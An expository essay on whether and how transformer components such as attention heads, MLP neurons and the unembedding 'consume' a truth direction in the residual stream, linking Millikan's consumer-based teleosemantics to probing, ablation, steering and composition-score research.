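# Which parts of a transformer consume a feature in the residual stream

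## Producers, consumers and the residual stream

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and alters that vector layer by layer. The last step produces a score for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, often describe the intermediate vectors as representing something, for instance that the text is in French or that a statement is true.

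A feature direction is a direction along which a model's vectors encode some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. To look for a truth direction, a researcher can run a language model on a few hundred statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" and record the vector at the last token of each. If the vectors for true statements lie mostly on one side of a plane and the vectors for false ones mostly on the other, the direction across that plane is a truth direction.

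Whether a network with such a direction represents truth depends on what it means to represent something. According to some philosophical theories, most notably Ruth Millikan's, what an internal state represents depends on the mechanism that uses it. That mechanism is often easy to identify in an animal, but in a transformer it could be a single attention head, an MLP layer, the final matrix that produces the scores, or all of the network after the point where the state occurs. Which of these we choose may affect what the state represents.

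### Why causes do not settle content

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. Because the newspaper caused the person's cat-state, the causal theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled newspapers, and that the person has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises it for neural networks, where an internal state can correlate with many things at once and the correlation alone does not determine which of them it represents.

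A truth direction is very prone to this problem. The true statements on the researcher's list may also be the ones that most people believe, that appear most often in the training text, or that lack the word "not". The direction will correlate with each of these properties to some degree.

Fred Dretske kept the link to causes and added the idea of function. On his later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can misrepresent because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. Millikan looked instead at what happens to the state after it arises.

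### Millikan's account

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) explains Millikan's theory with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, whose function is to make a representation for a consumer to use. The monkey that hears the call and reacts is the consumer. If fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes also set off the eagle call, then on a causal theory the call would have to mean "eagle or cloud or aeroplane". On Millikan's theory it would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up helps the monkeys only when there is one.

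Papineau also states the reasoning in general form. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E. R represents C, the condition under which B leads to E, and the producer's function is to make R when C holds. For the eagle call, R is the sound, B is the upward look, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle.

C can be rare. In a hypothetical example from Papineau, vervets are so cautious that the vast majority of their eagle calls are false alarms. Selection could well favour such a system, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", even though clouds would cause most of the calls.

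The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when the visual system produces a state and the motor system uses it. Papineau also allows for consumers whose function is to make further representations. For example, one part of the visual system detects edges, and another part uses its output to build representations of whole objects. This matters for transformers because nearly every component outputs another internal vector, and only the last step assigns scores to words.

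The theory uses two technical terms, the first of which is proper function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) roughly defines two ways an item can have F as a proper function. In the first, the item is a copy of earlier items that performed F, partly because of properties the copying preserved, and it exists because they performed F. In the second, the item is the product of a device that has F as its own function and normally performs F by making such items. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is part of why hearts exist now. *Biofunctions* (Millikan 2002) requires more than the lineage's survival. The lineage must have lasted because of a correlation between the trait and its effect, and there must have been actual competitors that lacked the trait and did worse.

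Because a thing's history determines its function, it can have a function it can't perform. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. The theory uses this to explain error. Tying function to history also has a consequence that many philosophers dislike. If scattered molecules came together by accident as an exact double of a living person, the double would have no ancestors of the right kind, so what looks like its heart would have no proper function. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold.

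The other term is Normal condition, with a capital N to mark it off from the statistical sense. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, builds it up from Millikan's notion of a Normal explanation, which is "a preponderant explanation for those historical cases where a proper function was performed". Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation has to mention. For a heart they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A longer explanation would add that gravity stayed constant. To keep gravity out of the meaning of every signal, Artiga takes only the least detailed Normal explanation, and this gives his definition of content: a state represents the condition which that explanation must mention to account for how the consumer performed its function. (Selection must also have shaped the producer and the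 consumer to fit one another, a requirement that goes by the name of co-adaptation.)

Karen Neander and others also appeal to functions, but they hold that content depends on what the producing mechanism has the function of detecting, rather than on the consumer. A story by Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the disagreement. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. There they happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski wants to say that the brain state represents red. On Millikan's theory it represents something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into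 a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result because she thinks that what causes a state and what it represents are different things.

In a language model, the gap between cause and benefit is at least as wide as it is for the kimu. A string of tokens causes a value along the truth direction, while training rewards good predictions of the next token. On a consumer-based theory, truth is part of that value's content only if we must mention truth to explain how some component helped with those predictions.

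### The residual stream

To look for consumers in a transformer one needs to know how its parts pass anything to each other. The standard description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the network keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for the token itself, and each component then adds its output. At any depth, therefore,

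*h* = embedding + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₖ

where *o*₁ to *o*ₖ are the outputs of all the components so far. The stream does no processing of its own. A component takes its input from the sum by a linear projection, which is what "reading" amounts to, and "writing" is just addition. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component adds something that cancels it.

Four kinds of component matter here:

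- An attention head moves information between tokens: it projects the stream at the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of the results, and adds that mix to the stream at the current position.
- An MLP layer works on one position at a time, taking many projections of the vector, passing each through a nonlinear function, and adding a combination of the results back.
- Normalization rescales the vector before a component reads it, so that a value along some direction counts in proportion to the size of the whole.
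- The unembedding is the final matrix, which compares the last residual-stream vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary and so gives every token its score, or logit.

The residual stream is a running sum in both large and small models, but the linear account of what happens along it is better supported in small ones. Elhage and colleagues mainly studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, left out normalization, and wrote that they had much less success understanding MLP layers.

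They also pointed out that the stream must be crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. The vectors that different components add therefore cannot all be orthogonal. Still, *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, reports that components write features into subspaces of only a few dimensions, from which later layers read them.

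### Write directions and read directions

A writer is a component that adds a vector to the residual stream, and the direction of that vector is its write direction. A later component projects the stream onto a vector of its own, its read direction. When a writer adds an amount *a* of the vector *w*, a component with read direction *r* receives *a* times the dot product *r*·*w*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) extends this to whole layers by multiplying the output weights of one layer with the input weights of another, and calls the products virtual weights. The vectors *r* and *w* need not be parallel, and in a crowded stream there is a good reason for them not to be.

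Take a stream with only two dimensions. One writer adds a feature *a* along (1, 0), and another adds a nuisance signal *n* along (1, 1). The state is

*h* = *a*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1) = (*a* + *n*, *n*)

A component that reads along (1, 0), the direction in which the feature was written, receives *a* + *n*, while one that reads along (1, −1) receives (*a* + *n*) − *n*, which is *a*. The best read direction is 45 degrees away from the write direction because a clean reading needs a vector at right angles to the nuisance direction (1, 1), and (1, 0) is not. This doesn't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating every vector together preserves all the dot products.

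Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and an eight-dimensional stream on a symbolic puzzle in which two names appear, one of them twice, and the model must produce the other. The model solved it perfectly. One head's output lay closest to the sum of the vectors for the correct and incorrect names, and the other's lay closest to their difference (correct − incorrect). Adding the sum and the difference cancels the incorrect name and leaves twice the correct one, which the unembedding converts into the answer. Someone looking for a head that simply writes the correct name would therefore miss how the model works. The match is only rough, since the second head also wrote partly along the correct name and partly along the sum.

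The example also shows why a probe's success doesn't establish that later components use a feature. A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a network's internal vectors to predict some property. In the two-dimensional case, a linear probe for *a* finds the direction (1, −1) and recovers the feature perfectly, however large the nuisance *n* is. If *n* is independent of *a* and has three times the standard deviation, a downstream component that reads along (1, 0) receives a value whose correlation with the feature is about 0.32. A component that reads along (0, 1) receives only *n*, which carries no information about the feature. The probe scores 100 per cent even if one of these is the only downstream component, because its score depends only on the vectors and the researcher's labels.

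Different ways of fitting a probe can return different directions. Instead of running a regression, a researcher might subtract the average vector for low *a* from the average vector for high *a*. If the nuisance is independent of *a*, the result is (1, 0), the write direction. Two people could therefore do their arithmetic correctly and still report truth directions for the same model that are 45 degrees apart. There may be no component that reads either one.

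This problem is worse in larger models if a result that Landau and Keren report from Gröger and colleagues carries over to probes. As models grow, so does the number of possible spurious correlations between their activations and any property being tested. Gröger and colleagues studied measures of similarity between models, and many of the similarities shrank or disappeared once they corrected for this growth. A probe in a stream of ten thousand dimensions plausibly faces a similar problem. Testing it on fresh statements removes only part of the problem, since a correlation with, say, common wording may hold in those statements too.

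### Ablation

Researchers find out what a network uses by changing something and observing the effect on the output. The simplest method is ablation, in which they remove a component's output from the residual stream, or the state's value along one direction, then run the rest of the network and compare the result with the original. Subtracting (*h*·*u*)*u* from the state *h* removes its value along a unit vector *u*. Researchers often substitute the average value instead of zero, so that later components don't receive an input unlike any in training.

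Ablation is less simple than it sounds because write and read directions differ. Here is what three components receive in the two-dimensional example before and after removing a direction.

| Read direction | Original state | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | *a* | −*n* | 0 |
| (1, 0) | *a* + *n* | 0 | *a*/2 + *n* |
| (0, 1) | *n* | *n* | *a*/2 + *n* |

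Removing the write direction takes the feature away from every component, but the component that had read it cleanly now receives the nuisance with its sign reversed. If the model's output gets worse, part of the damage may come from this new noise rather than from the loss of the feature. Removing (1, −1), the direction that a probe would find, reduces the first component's input to zero but leaves half of the feature in the second's input. It also adds half of the feature to the third's input, which had contained none. An ablation can thus make a component respond to a feature that does not affect it in the intact network. The method can still be useful, but the result depends on which direction the researcher removes and which later components read what is left.

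"Ablation" is also used more loosely. Adhikari "ablated" position information by retraining the same architecture without position embeddings, the vectors that mark where each token stands. Accuracy fell from 100 to about 70 per cent. This shows what a network can learn without the information, but not how far the original weights relied on position, because the new network could develop other methods and its heads did attend differently.

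### Readers and consumers

If a careful experiment shows that a component's output changes when the state changes along the truth direction, the component is a reader of that direction. Calling it a reader doesn't imply that reading the direction is its purpose. A component can be a reader merely because its read direction happens not to be orthogonal to the truth direction.

A consumer is a reader that also has the function of using the state, so its success depends on how things are. This distinction between readers and consumers follows Millikan's distinction between two notions of function. Robert Cummins described a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. In the rain cycle, clouds have the function of producing rain, which helps explain how lakes and rivers refill. But rain is not the purpose of clouds, so a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned.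 Functions in Cummins's sense help explain how a system works, while proper functions help explain why a part is there. Ablation and similar experiments reveal functions in Cummins's sense, which are enough to identify readers. Identifying a consumer also requires knowing something about history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) states that teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes Millikan's, requires the right history of selection and the right downstream use in addition to variation with the environment.

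If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model, the two networks would behave identically, and every reader in one would have a match in the other. On Millikan's definition, the randomly generated network would contain no consumers, since nothing in it is there because of what it did before. The trained network may have the right kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens the pressure of training on a model's weights to natural selection, but it is harder to say whether training shapes writers and readers to fit each other in the way Millikan requires.

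A trained network can also contain readers that are poor candidates for consumers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading what is there and writing its negative. If such a neuron cleared the truth direction, its output would depend on the value there as closely as any output could, and ablation would confirm it as a reader. But it would clear the direction equally well whether the statement in the text was true or false, and whether the value was right or wrong, so we could explain how it performed its function without mentioning truth.

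A plausible consumer is an attention head that carries the same value from the end of a statement to a later position, where the model has been given a question about whether the statement was correct and has to predict "yes" or "no". If the value is wrong, the prediction gets worse, at least where the text goes on to give the correct answer. If training kept the head's weights because they helped in such cases, explaining the head's success requires mentioning whether the statements were true, or something that correlated with their truth in the training text.

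## How attention heads read a direction

An attention head can use the truth direction by carrying a truth value from the end of a statement to a later question. Another head might use the same value to choose which of several statements to copy from, without copying the value itself. These uses go through different weights, and on a consumer-based theory, a difference in use can change what the direction represents.

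### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has four weight matrices, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*. At every position *i*, the head multiplies the normalized residual-stream vector *x*ᵢ by the first three to get a query *Qx*ᵢ, a key *Kx*ᵢ and a value *Vx*ᵢ. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this research, *x*ᵢ has 768 dimensions, while the query, key and value have only 64 each. *Q*, *K* and *V* therefore each discard most of the stream, and a direction can affect a head's keys without affecting its values.

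The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* give a score:

*s*ᵢⱼ = (*Qx*ᵢ)·(*Kx*ⱼ) / √*m*

Here *m* is the number of dimensions in a query. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*s*ᵢₗ)

The sum runs over position *i* and all earlier positions. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and *O* maps the average back into the stream:

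output at *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *OVx*ⱼ

*Q* and *K* appear only in the attention score, so researchers group them as the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. *V* and *O* form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

To follow a single direction through these formulas, let *a*ᵢ be the amount of the truth direction *t* at position *i*, so that *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*t*, where *y*ᵢ is everything else. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, splits the score this way for the output of an earlier head, and the same algebra works for a direction. With *B* short for *Q*ᵀ*K*/√*m*,

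*s*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢᵀ*By*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ(*y*ᵢᵀ*Bt*) + *a*ᵢ(*t*ᵀ*By*ⱼ) + *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ(*t*ᵀ*Bt*)

The term with *a*ⱼ alone is the key reading, in which the truth value at the position the head might copy from changes the score by an amount that depends on the current position. The term with *a*ᵢ alone is the query reading, in which the truth value at the current position affects where the head attends. The term with both is large only if the truth direction affects both the query and the key. In the value reading, a truth value *a*ⱼ contributes *A*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ*OVt* to the output, and this contribution always lies along *OVt*.

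### An example with two tokens

Suppose a text contains two statements, and a head at a later position attends only to the last token of each. If both attention scores are 0, each token gets an attention weight of 0.5. Let the values be single numbers, 8 for the first statement's last token and 0 for the second's. The head's output is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

If the first token gains a component along the truth direction, and the head reads this direction through its key weights, the first score might rise from 0 to ln 3. Since exp(ln 3) = 3 and exp(0) = 1, the attention weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The head still copies the same two values, but in these new proportions, so the output rises to 6.

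If the head instead reads the direction through its value weights, attention stays at 0.5 on each token and the value changes. If the value rises from 8 to 12, the output is again 0.5 × 12 = 6.

Someone who measured only the head's output could not distinguish these cases. The outputs would differ if both tokens started with a value of 8. Reading the direction through the keys would leave the output at 8, because any weighted average of 8 and 8 is 8, while reading it through the values would raise the output to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. To find out how a head uses a direction, a researcher therefore has to record the attention weights as well, or change the keys and values separately.

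### Why a uniform change cancels in the keys

Keys matter only through the differences between them. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove this in a study of steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal states. Add the same vector *c* to every key. Each score for position *i* then grows by (*Qx*ᵢ)·*c*/√*m*, which is the same number for every *j*. Call it *b*. The new attention weight is

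exp(*s*ᵢⱼ + *b*) / Σₗ exp(*s*ᵢₗ + *b*) = exp(*b*) exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*b*) Σₗ exp(*s*ᵢₗ)) = *A*ᵢⱼ

In the example, scores of ln 3 + 5 and 5 still give weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

Adding *c* to every value adds *c* to their weighted average, because the attention weights sum to 1. Adding *c* to the query instead multiplies the ratio between the attention on *j* and the attention on *l* by exp(*c*·(*Kx*ⱼ − *Kx*ₗ)/√*m*), so this has an effect only where the keys differ.

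A head that reads the truth direction only through its keys attends the same way whether the truth value is 1 at every position, as in a wholly true passage, or −1 at every position, as in a wholly false one. It can still single out one false statement among nine true ones. If such a head is a consumer, the most natural condition for its success is that the statement that gets the most attention is truer than the others.

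A common test for readers is to add a direction at every position and watch for a change in behaviour. Because of the cancellation, this test can miss a head that reads the direction only through its keys. Torop and colleagues prove that adding a vector to a layer's attention input at every position has the same effect on its heads as adding the corresponding vectors to their queries and values and leaving the keys unchanged. Adding the direction at only some positions avoids the problem.

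Normalization is one of two features of real models that weaken the result. The proof covers vectors added after normalization. If a researcher instead adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position, normalization then divides each position's vector by that vector's size. Suppose two positions both have scores of 0, the added vector would contribute 2 ln 3 to each, and normalization divides the first position's vector by 1 and the second's by 2. The contributions become 2 ln 3 and ln 3, and the difference of ln 3 raises attention to the first position from 0.5 to 0.75. When the vectors have similar sizes, the cancellation is still nearly exact.

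Many recent language models, however, use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Wang writes the comparison as *q*ᵢᵀ*R*(*i*−*j*)*k*ⱼ, where the distance sets the rotation *R*(*i*−*j*). If every key contains *c* before the rotation, each score gains *q*ᵢᵀ*R*(*i*−*j*)*c*, which varies with *j* and does not cancel. The head therefore attends more to some distances than others, whichever tokens are there. A uniform truth value could make a head attend to nearer statements, but it could not help the head pick out the true ones.

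Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proofs but say the arguments extend to it with minor changes. This is true for a vector added to the keys after the rotation, but for a vector already in the residual stream, the cancellation is only approximate and works best over distances where the rotation is small.

### Steering the queries and the values

Torop and colleagues also steered two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, towards truthfulness. They recorded the models' queries and values on questions with true answers and on questions with false ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. They added it at every position in the heads where it separated the two groups best. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It shows the percentage of multiple-choice answers that were correct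 and the percentage of open answers that the language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated both true and informative.

| What they steered | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open answers | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.0 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Queries | 84.4 | 65.8 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Values | 79.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 82.7 |

Query steering did better on multiple choice and value steering on open answers. Torop and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so shifting attention towards that answer helps. This is plausible, but on multiple choice the two methods differed by only about 13 of the 243 test questions in Llama and 2 in Gemma.

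The value results are also weaker evidence about heads than they look. Adding one vector to every value adds a fixed vector to the head's output, whatever the text is. The improvement shows that later components respond to that vector, and it would have been the same even if the head had never read anything about truth through its values. Query steering does test the head, since its effect depends on which keys are present, but it shows how the head responds to an inserted vector, and the unsteered model may never produce such a query.

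In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) asked why query steering often damages a model's other abilities. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80 per cent of a head's attention, and steering moved attention from those tokens to less informative ones. Luo and colleagues then removed the steering vector's components along the directions in which the keys varied most. A vector at right angles to every difference between keys has no effect, so removing enough directions was bound to stop the steering. Surprisingly, removing directions that covered only 20 per cent of the variance in the keys largely eliminated the effect on truthfulness.

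Luo and colleagues had estimated these directions from tasks such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The truthfulness vector therefore seems to have worked through the same differences between keys that the heads rely on for ordinary tasks, rather than through separate keys about truth. But the overlap is not complete. When they removed only the components that drew attention away from the important tokens, steering kept over 95 per cent of its effect and did a fifth to a seventh as much damage.

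### Composition scores

Steering requires running the model, but the weights alone give some indication of which heads read from which. An earlier head writes through its OV matrix, and a later head can read the result through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and they proposed a score for the strength of the connection:

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

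*W* is the writer's OV matrix. *R* is the reader's OV matrix for a value reading, *Q*ᵀ*K* for a key reading, and the transpose of *Q*ᵀ*K* for a query reading. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

When the writer has one write direction and the reader has one read direction, *C* is the absolute value of the cosine between them. For larger matrices, Wang shows that *C*² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between each write direction and each read direction. If the reader and writer were randomly oriented, the expected value of *C*² would be one divided by the number of dimensions in the stream, which makes *C* about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

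Because *C* averages over directions, it can be low even when two heads are strongly connected through one direction. Suppose one head writes along 64 directions and a later head reads along 64, each with equal strength in all of its directions. One write direction coincides with one read direction, and all other pairs are at right angles. Whatever the first head writes along the shared direction reaches the second head intact. Yet *C*² is 1/64 × 1/64, so *C* is 0.016, less than half the chance level. Scoring only the shared write direction raises *C* to 0.125, more than three times chance.

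*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports this kind of noise in GPT-2 small. It examines a circuit, previously traced by Kevin Wang and colleagues, that lets the model continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head marks the repeated name. Several inhibition heads read that mark through their values and write a signal, which a mover head reads through its query. The mover head then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". Although these heads were known to interact, their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random pairs.

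Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into parts that each have one read direction and one write direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. In one inhibition head, one part's connection to the mover head scored five standard deviations above the average.

They tested whether such parts mattered by deleting them from the weights and measuring the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring part of each inhibition head lowered the difference from 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping only the strongest part, judged by the size of the weights, lowered it to 0.04. The composition score therefore identified parts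 that the size of the weights would have missed.

These parts carried a position. When the researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a chosen amount of a single write direction, the mover head avoided names in one place in the sentence if the amount was positive and in another if it was negative, whatever the names were. The same directions mattered in a shopping-list task, where the text names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Setting three of the parts according to the position of the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects, and raised it to about 51 per cent with eight. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the settings, so the gain shows that the mover head responds to these directions, but not that the model could have found better settings by itself.

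The method worked less well for keys. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It can do this because a previous-token head has marked each position with the token before it. Merullo and colleagues found that no single part of the previous-token head stood out in its connection to the induction head's keys. They also could not calculate query and key scores for models with rotary encoding, which applies a rotation between *Q* and *K*.

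Wang later scored every pair of heads in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs scored significantly above chance for key readings and 34 per cent significantly below it. For value readings, the figures were 25 and 65 per cent. Scores above chance are too common to identify a meaningful connection, so Wang compared each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance between layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. Among them, the previous-token head that Merullo and colleagues had examined was the top-ranked key-side writer into every induction head. The two findings are consistent if the connection is spread over many of the head's 64 parts, so that no single part stands out.

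Wang's map also includes models with rotary position embeddings. But a score that uses only *Q* and *K* leaves out the rotation, so it is exact only when a token attends to itself.

To test the map, Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by the strength of their connections and took the group of 30 that contained all five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 at their average values removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random groups of the same size. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent. The connection scores evidently help find heads that work together, but an experiment that disables a fifth of the model's heads doesn't test the connection between any particular pair.

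### What the weights leave out

A composition score does not reflect which inputs occur, so a head's write direction may match a later head's read direction perfectly even if no ordinary text makes the first head write along that direction. Wang therefore describes the map as showing potential connectivity rather than traffic. A value connection also has no effect on texts where the later head does not attend to the relevant position.

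The softmax adds a further problem for key readings. If a head writes the same vector at every position, it could have the highest possible score for a later head's keys and still, without rotary encoding, never change that head's attention. The vector would add the same amount to every attention score for a given query, and the softmax cancels any such constant.

Measurements made by running the model can still mislead. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that compose with a given head in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. Two first-layer heads that detect repeated tokens almost always took the top two places. But the same pattern appeared on comparison prompts without the repetition, because these heads write something at every position. Their high ranking was therefore not evidence that later heads used information about repetition.

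For a truth direction *t*, one can substitute *t* for *W* and score it against the query, key and value weights of every head. The highest-scoring heads would be reasonable candidates for readers of the direction. Experiments on actual statements are needed to test whether any of them reads it when the model processes those statements.

### When the state is a relation

All of this treats the truth direction as what a head might consume. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that relations between vectors, as well as directions, can be vehicles (bearers of content) in a transformer.

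Any two vectors are related in countless ways, but Mallory argues that a relation represents something only if the system has an operation that uses it. He finds no operation that compares the vectors of two words in a recurrent neural network, an older design that compresses the text into a single hidden state. An attention head has one, the dot product of a query and a key, so it makes usable some information that was only implicit in the relation between the vectors at two positions. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe Mallory's view as pluralism about what carries content in a language model.

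The score formula supports Mallory here. In the two-token example, suppose the first token has a truth value of 1, which the head reads through its keys. Attention on that token is 0.75 if the query multiplies the value by ln 3, falls to 0.25 if it multiplies it by −ln 3, and stays at 0.5 if it multiplies it by 0. The truth value is the same in all three cases, so attention also depends on the query and, through the softmax, on the scores of all the other positions. The relevant relation therefore involves more than two vectors.

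Training can build many relations between activations into a QK matrix, and closeness is only one of them, so Mallory's description of the QK score as a distance is too narrow. The score usually changes if the two vectors swap places, and similar vectors need not score highly. In the small two-head model that Adhikari trained, one head's QK matrix had an eigenvalue of about −17.5. Two tokens whose activations both pointed along the corresponding eigenvector would get a strongly negative score because they were alike.

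A relational vehicle can also be simple. Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that human language depends on "supralinear" formats, while the transformer architecture supports linear ones at best. Mallory could accept this, since an attention score is one number for a pair of positions.

On a consumer-based theory, whether the state that an attention head consumes includes the query may depend on when the head was useful during training. Suppose it was useful only when the question at the later position was which statement was true, so that the query multiplied the truth value by roughly the same amount each time. The truth values at the statements would then be enough to explain the head's success, and the query would be part of the background, like the constant gravity that Artiga leaves out of the explanation of how a heart works. If the head was also useful when the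 question was which statement was false, any explanation of its success would have to include the query, and the state would be a relation between the query and the truth values.

Mallory's argument has much less support when a head reads a direction through its values. With the attention weights fixed, a truth value of 2 contributes twice as much as a truth value of 1, whatever the vectors at other positions are. In the circuit from *Talking Heads*, the inhibition heads read the mark for a repeated name through their values. Adding or removing that mark at a single name's position was enough to change which name the mover head avoided.

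The mixed term *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ(*t*ᵀ*Bt*) depends on the truth values at both positions and stays the same if both change sign. A head in which this term dominated would respond to whether two statements agreed in truth value, not to whether either was true. Wang found the corresponding effect fairly weak in GPT-2 small. When an earlier head's output enters both the queries and the keys of a later head, the combined score is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two separate scores. This figure is for a head's whole output, though, so a particular feature could be an exception.

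A relation between positions can also be turned into a direction that later heads read. The head that marks a repeated name compares the second "John" with the first, so its attention depends on a relation between two positions. It then writes the result as a direction at one of them. The inhibition heads read only that direction, but their success still depends on the name having occurred earlier.

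## How MLP layers, the final normalization and the unembedding read a direction

Suppose attention heads have carried a truth value to the position where a model must answer "yes" or "no". The right answer also depends on the question, since a true statement calls for "yes" after "Is that correct?" and "no" after "Is that wrong?", and a false statement calls for the opposite. No weighted sum of the truth value and the type of question gives the right answer in all four cases. An MLP layer can combine the two correctly because it applies a nonlinear function to its input.

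### Neurons and thresholds

Each neuron in an MLP layer projects the normalized state *x* onto its input weights *r*, adds a fixed number *b*, and applies a nonlinear function σ:

*n* = σ(*r*·*x* + *b*)

The neuron then adds *n* times its output weights *w* to the residual stream. Its read direction is therefore *r* and its write direction is *w*.

The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With *b* = −1, the neuron outputs 0 unless *r*·*x* exceeds a threshold of 1. Suppose the truth value contributes 0.8 to *r*·*x*, and a second feature, which marks that the text already contains a question about whether the statement is correct, contributes 0.6. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.4, so the output is 0.4. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, the GELU, which gives the outputs in the last column.

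| Features present | *r*·*x* + *b* | Output with ReLU | Output with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 | −0.159 |
| Truth value | −0.2 | 0 | −0.084 |
| Question | −0.4 | 0 | −0.138 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.262 |

This neuron's response to the truth value depends on the other features in the state. When both features are present, removing either one lowers the ReLU output by 0.4, so the two effects add up to twice the output. When neither is present, adding just one does nothing. If other features had already contributed 2, the truth value would raise the output by its full 0.8. With a GELU, the threshold is softer but the features still interact. The truth value alone raises the output by 0.075 and the question alone by 0.021, but both together raise it by 0.421, more than four times the sum of the separate increases.

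An experiment on bare statements such as "Paris is in France" could therefore miss this neuron, because it responds to the truth direction mainly in texts where somebody has asked the question. Those are also the texts where its response is most likely to have helped during training.

### Gated MLPs

Many recent models, including those in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two read directions, *g* and *r*, and multiplies the results:

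*n* = σ(*g*·*x*)(*r*·*x*)

If the truth direction *t* affects only *r*·*x*, the gate σ(*g*·*x*) scales the truth value's effect on the output. With a gate of 2, truth values of 1 and −1 might give outputs of 2 and −2, and with a gate of 0 both give 0. If the truth direction affects only *g*·*x*, the truth value instead scales the effect of some other feature. A higher truth value raises the output on texts where *r*·*x* is positive and lowers it where *r*·*x* is negative. An ungated ReLU neuron can't do this, because the sign of *r*·*t* determines whether a higher truth value can raise its output or lower it.

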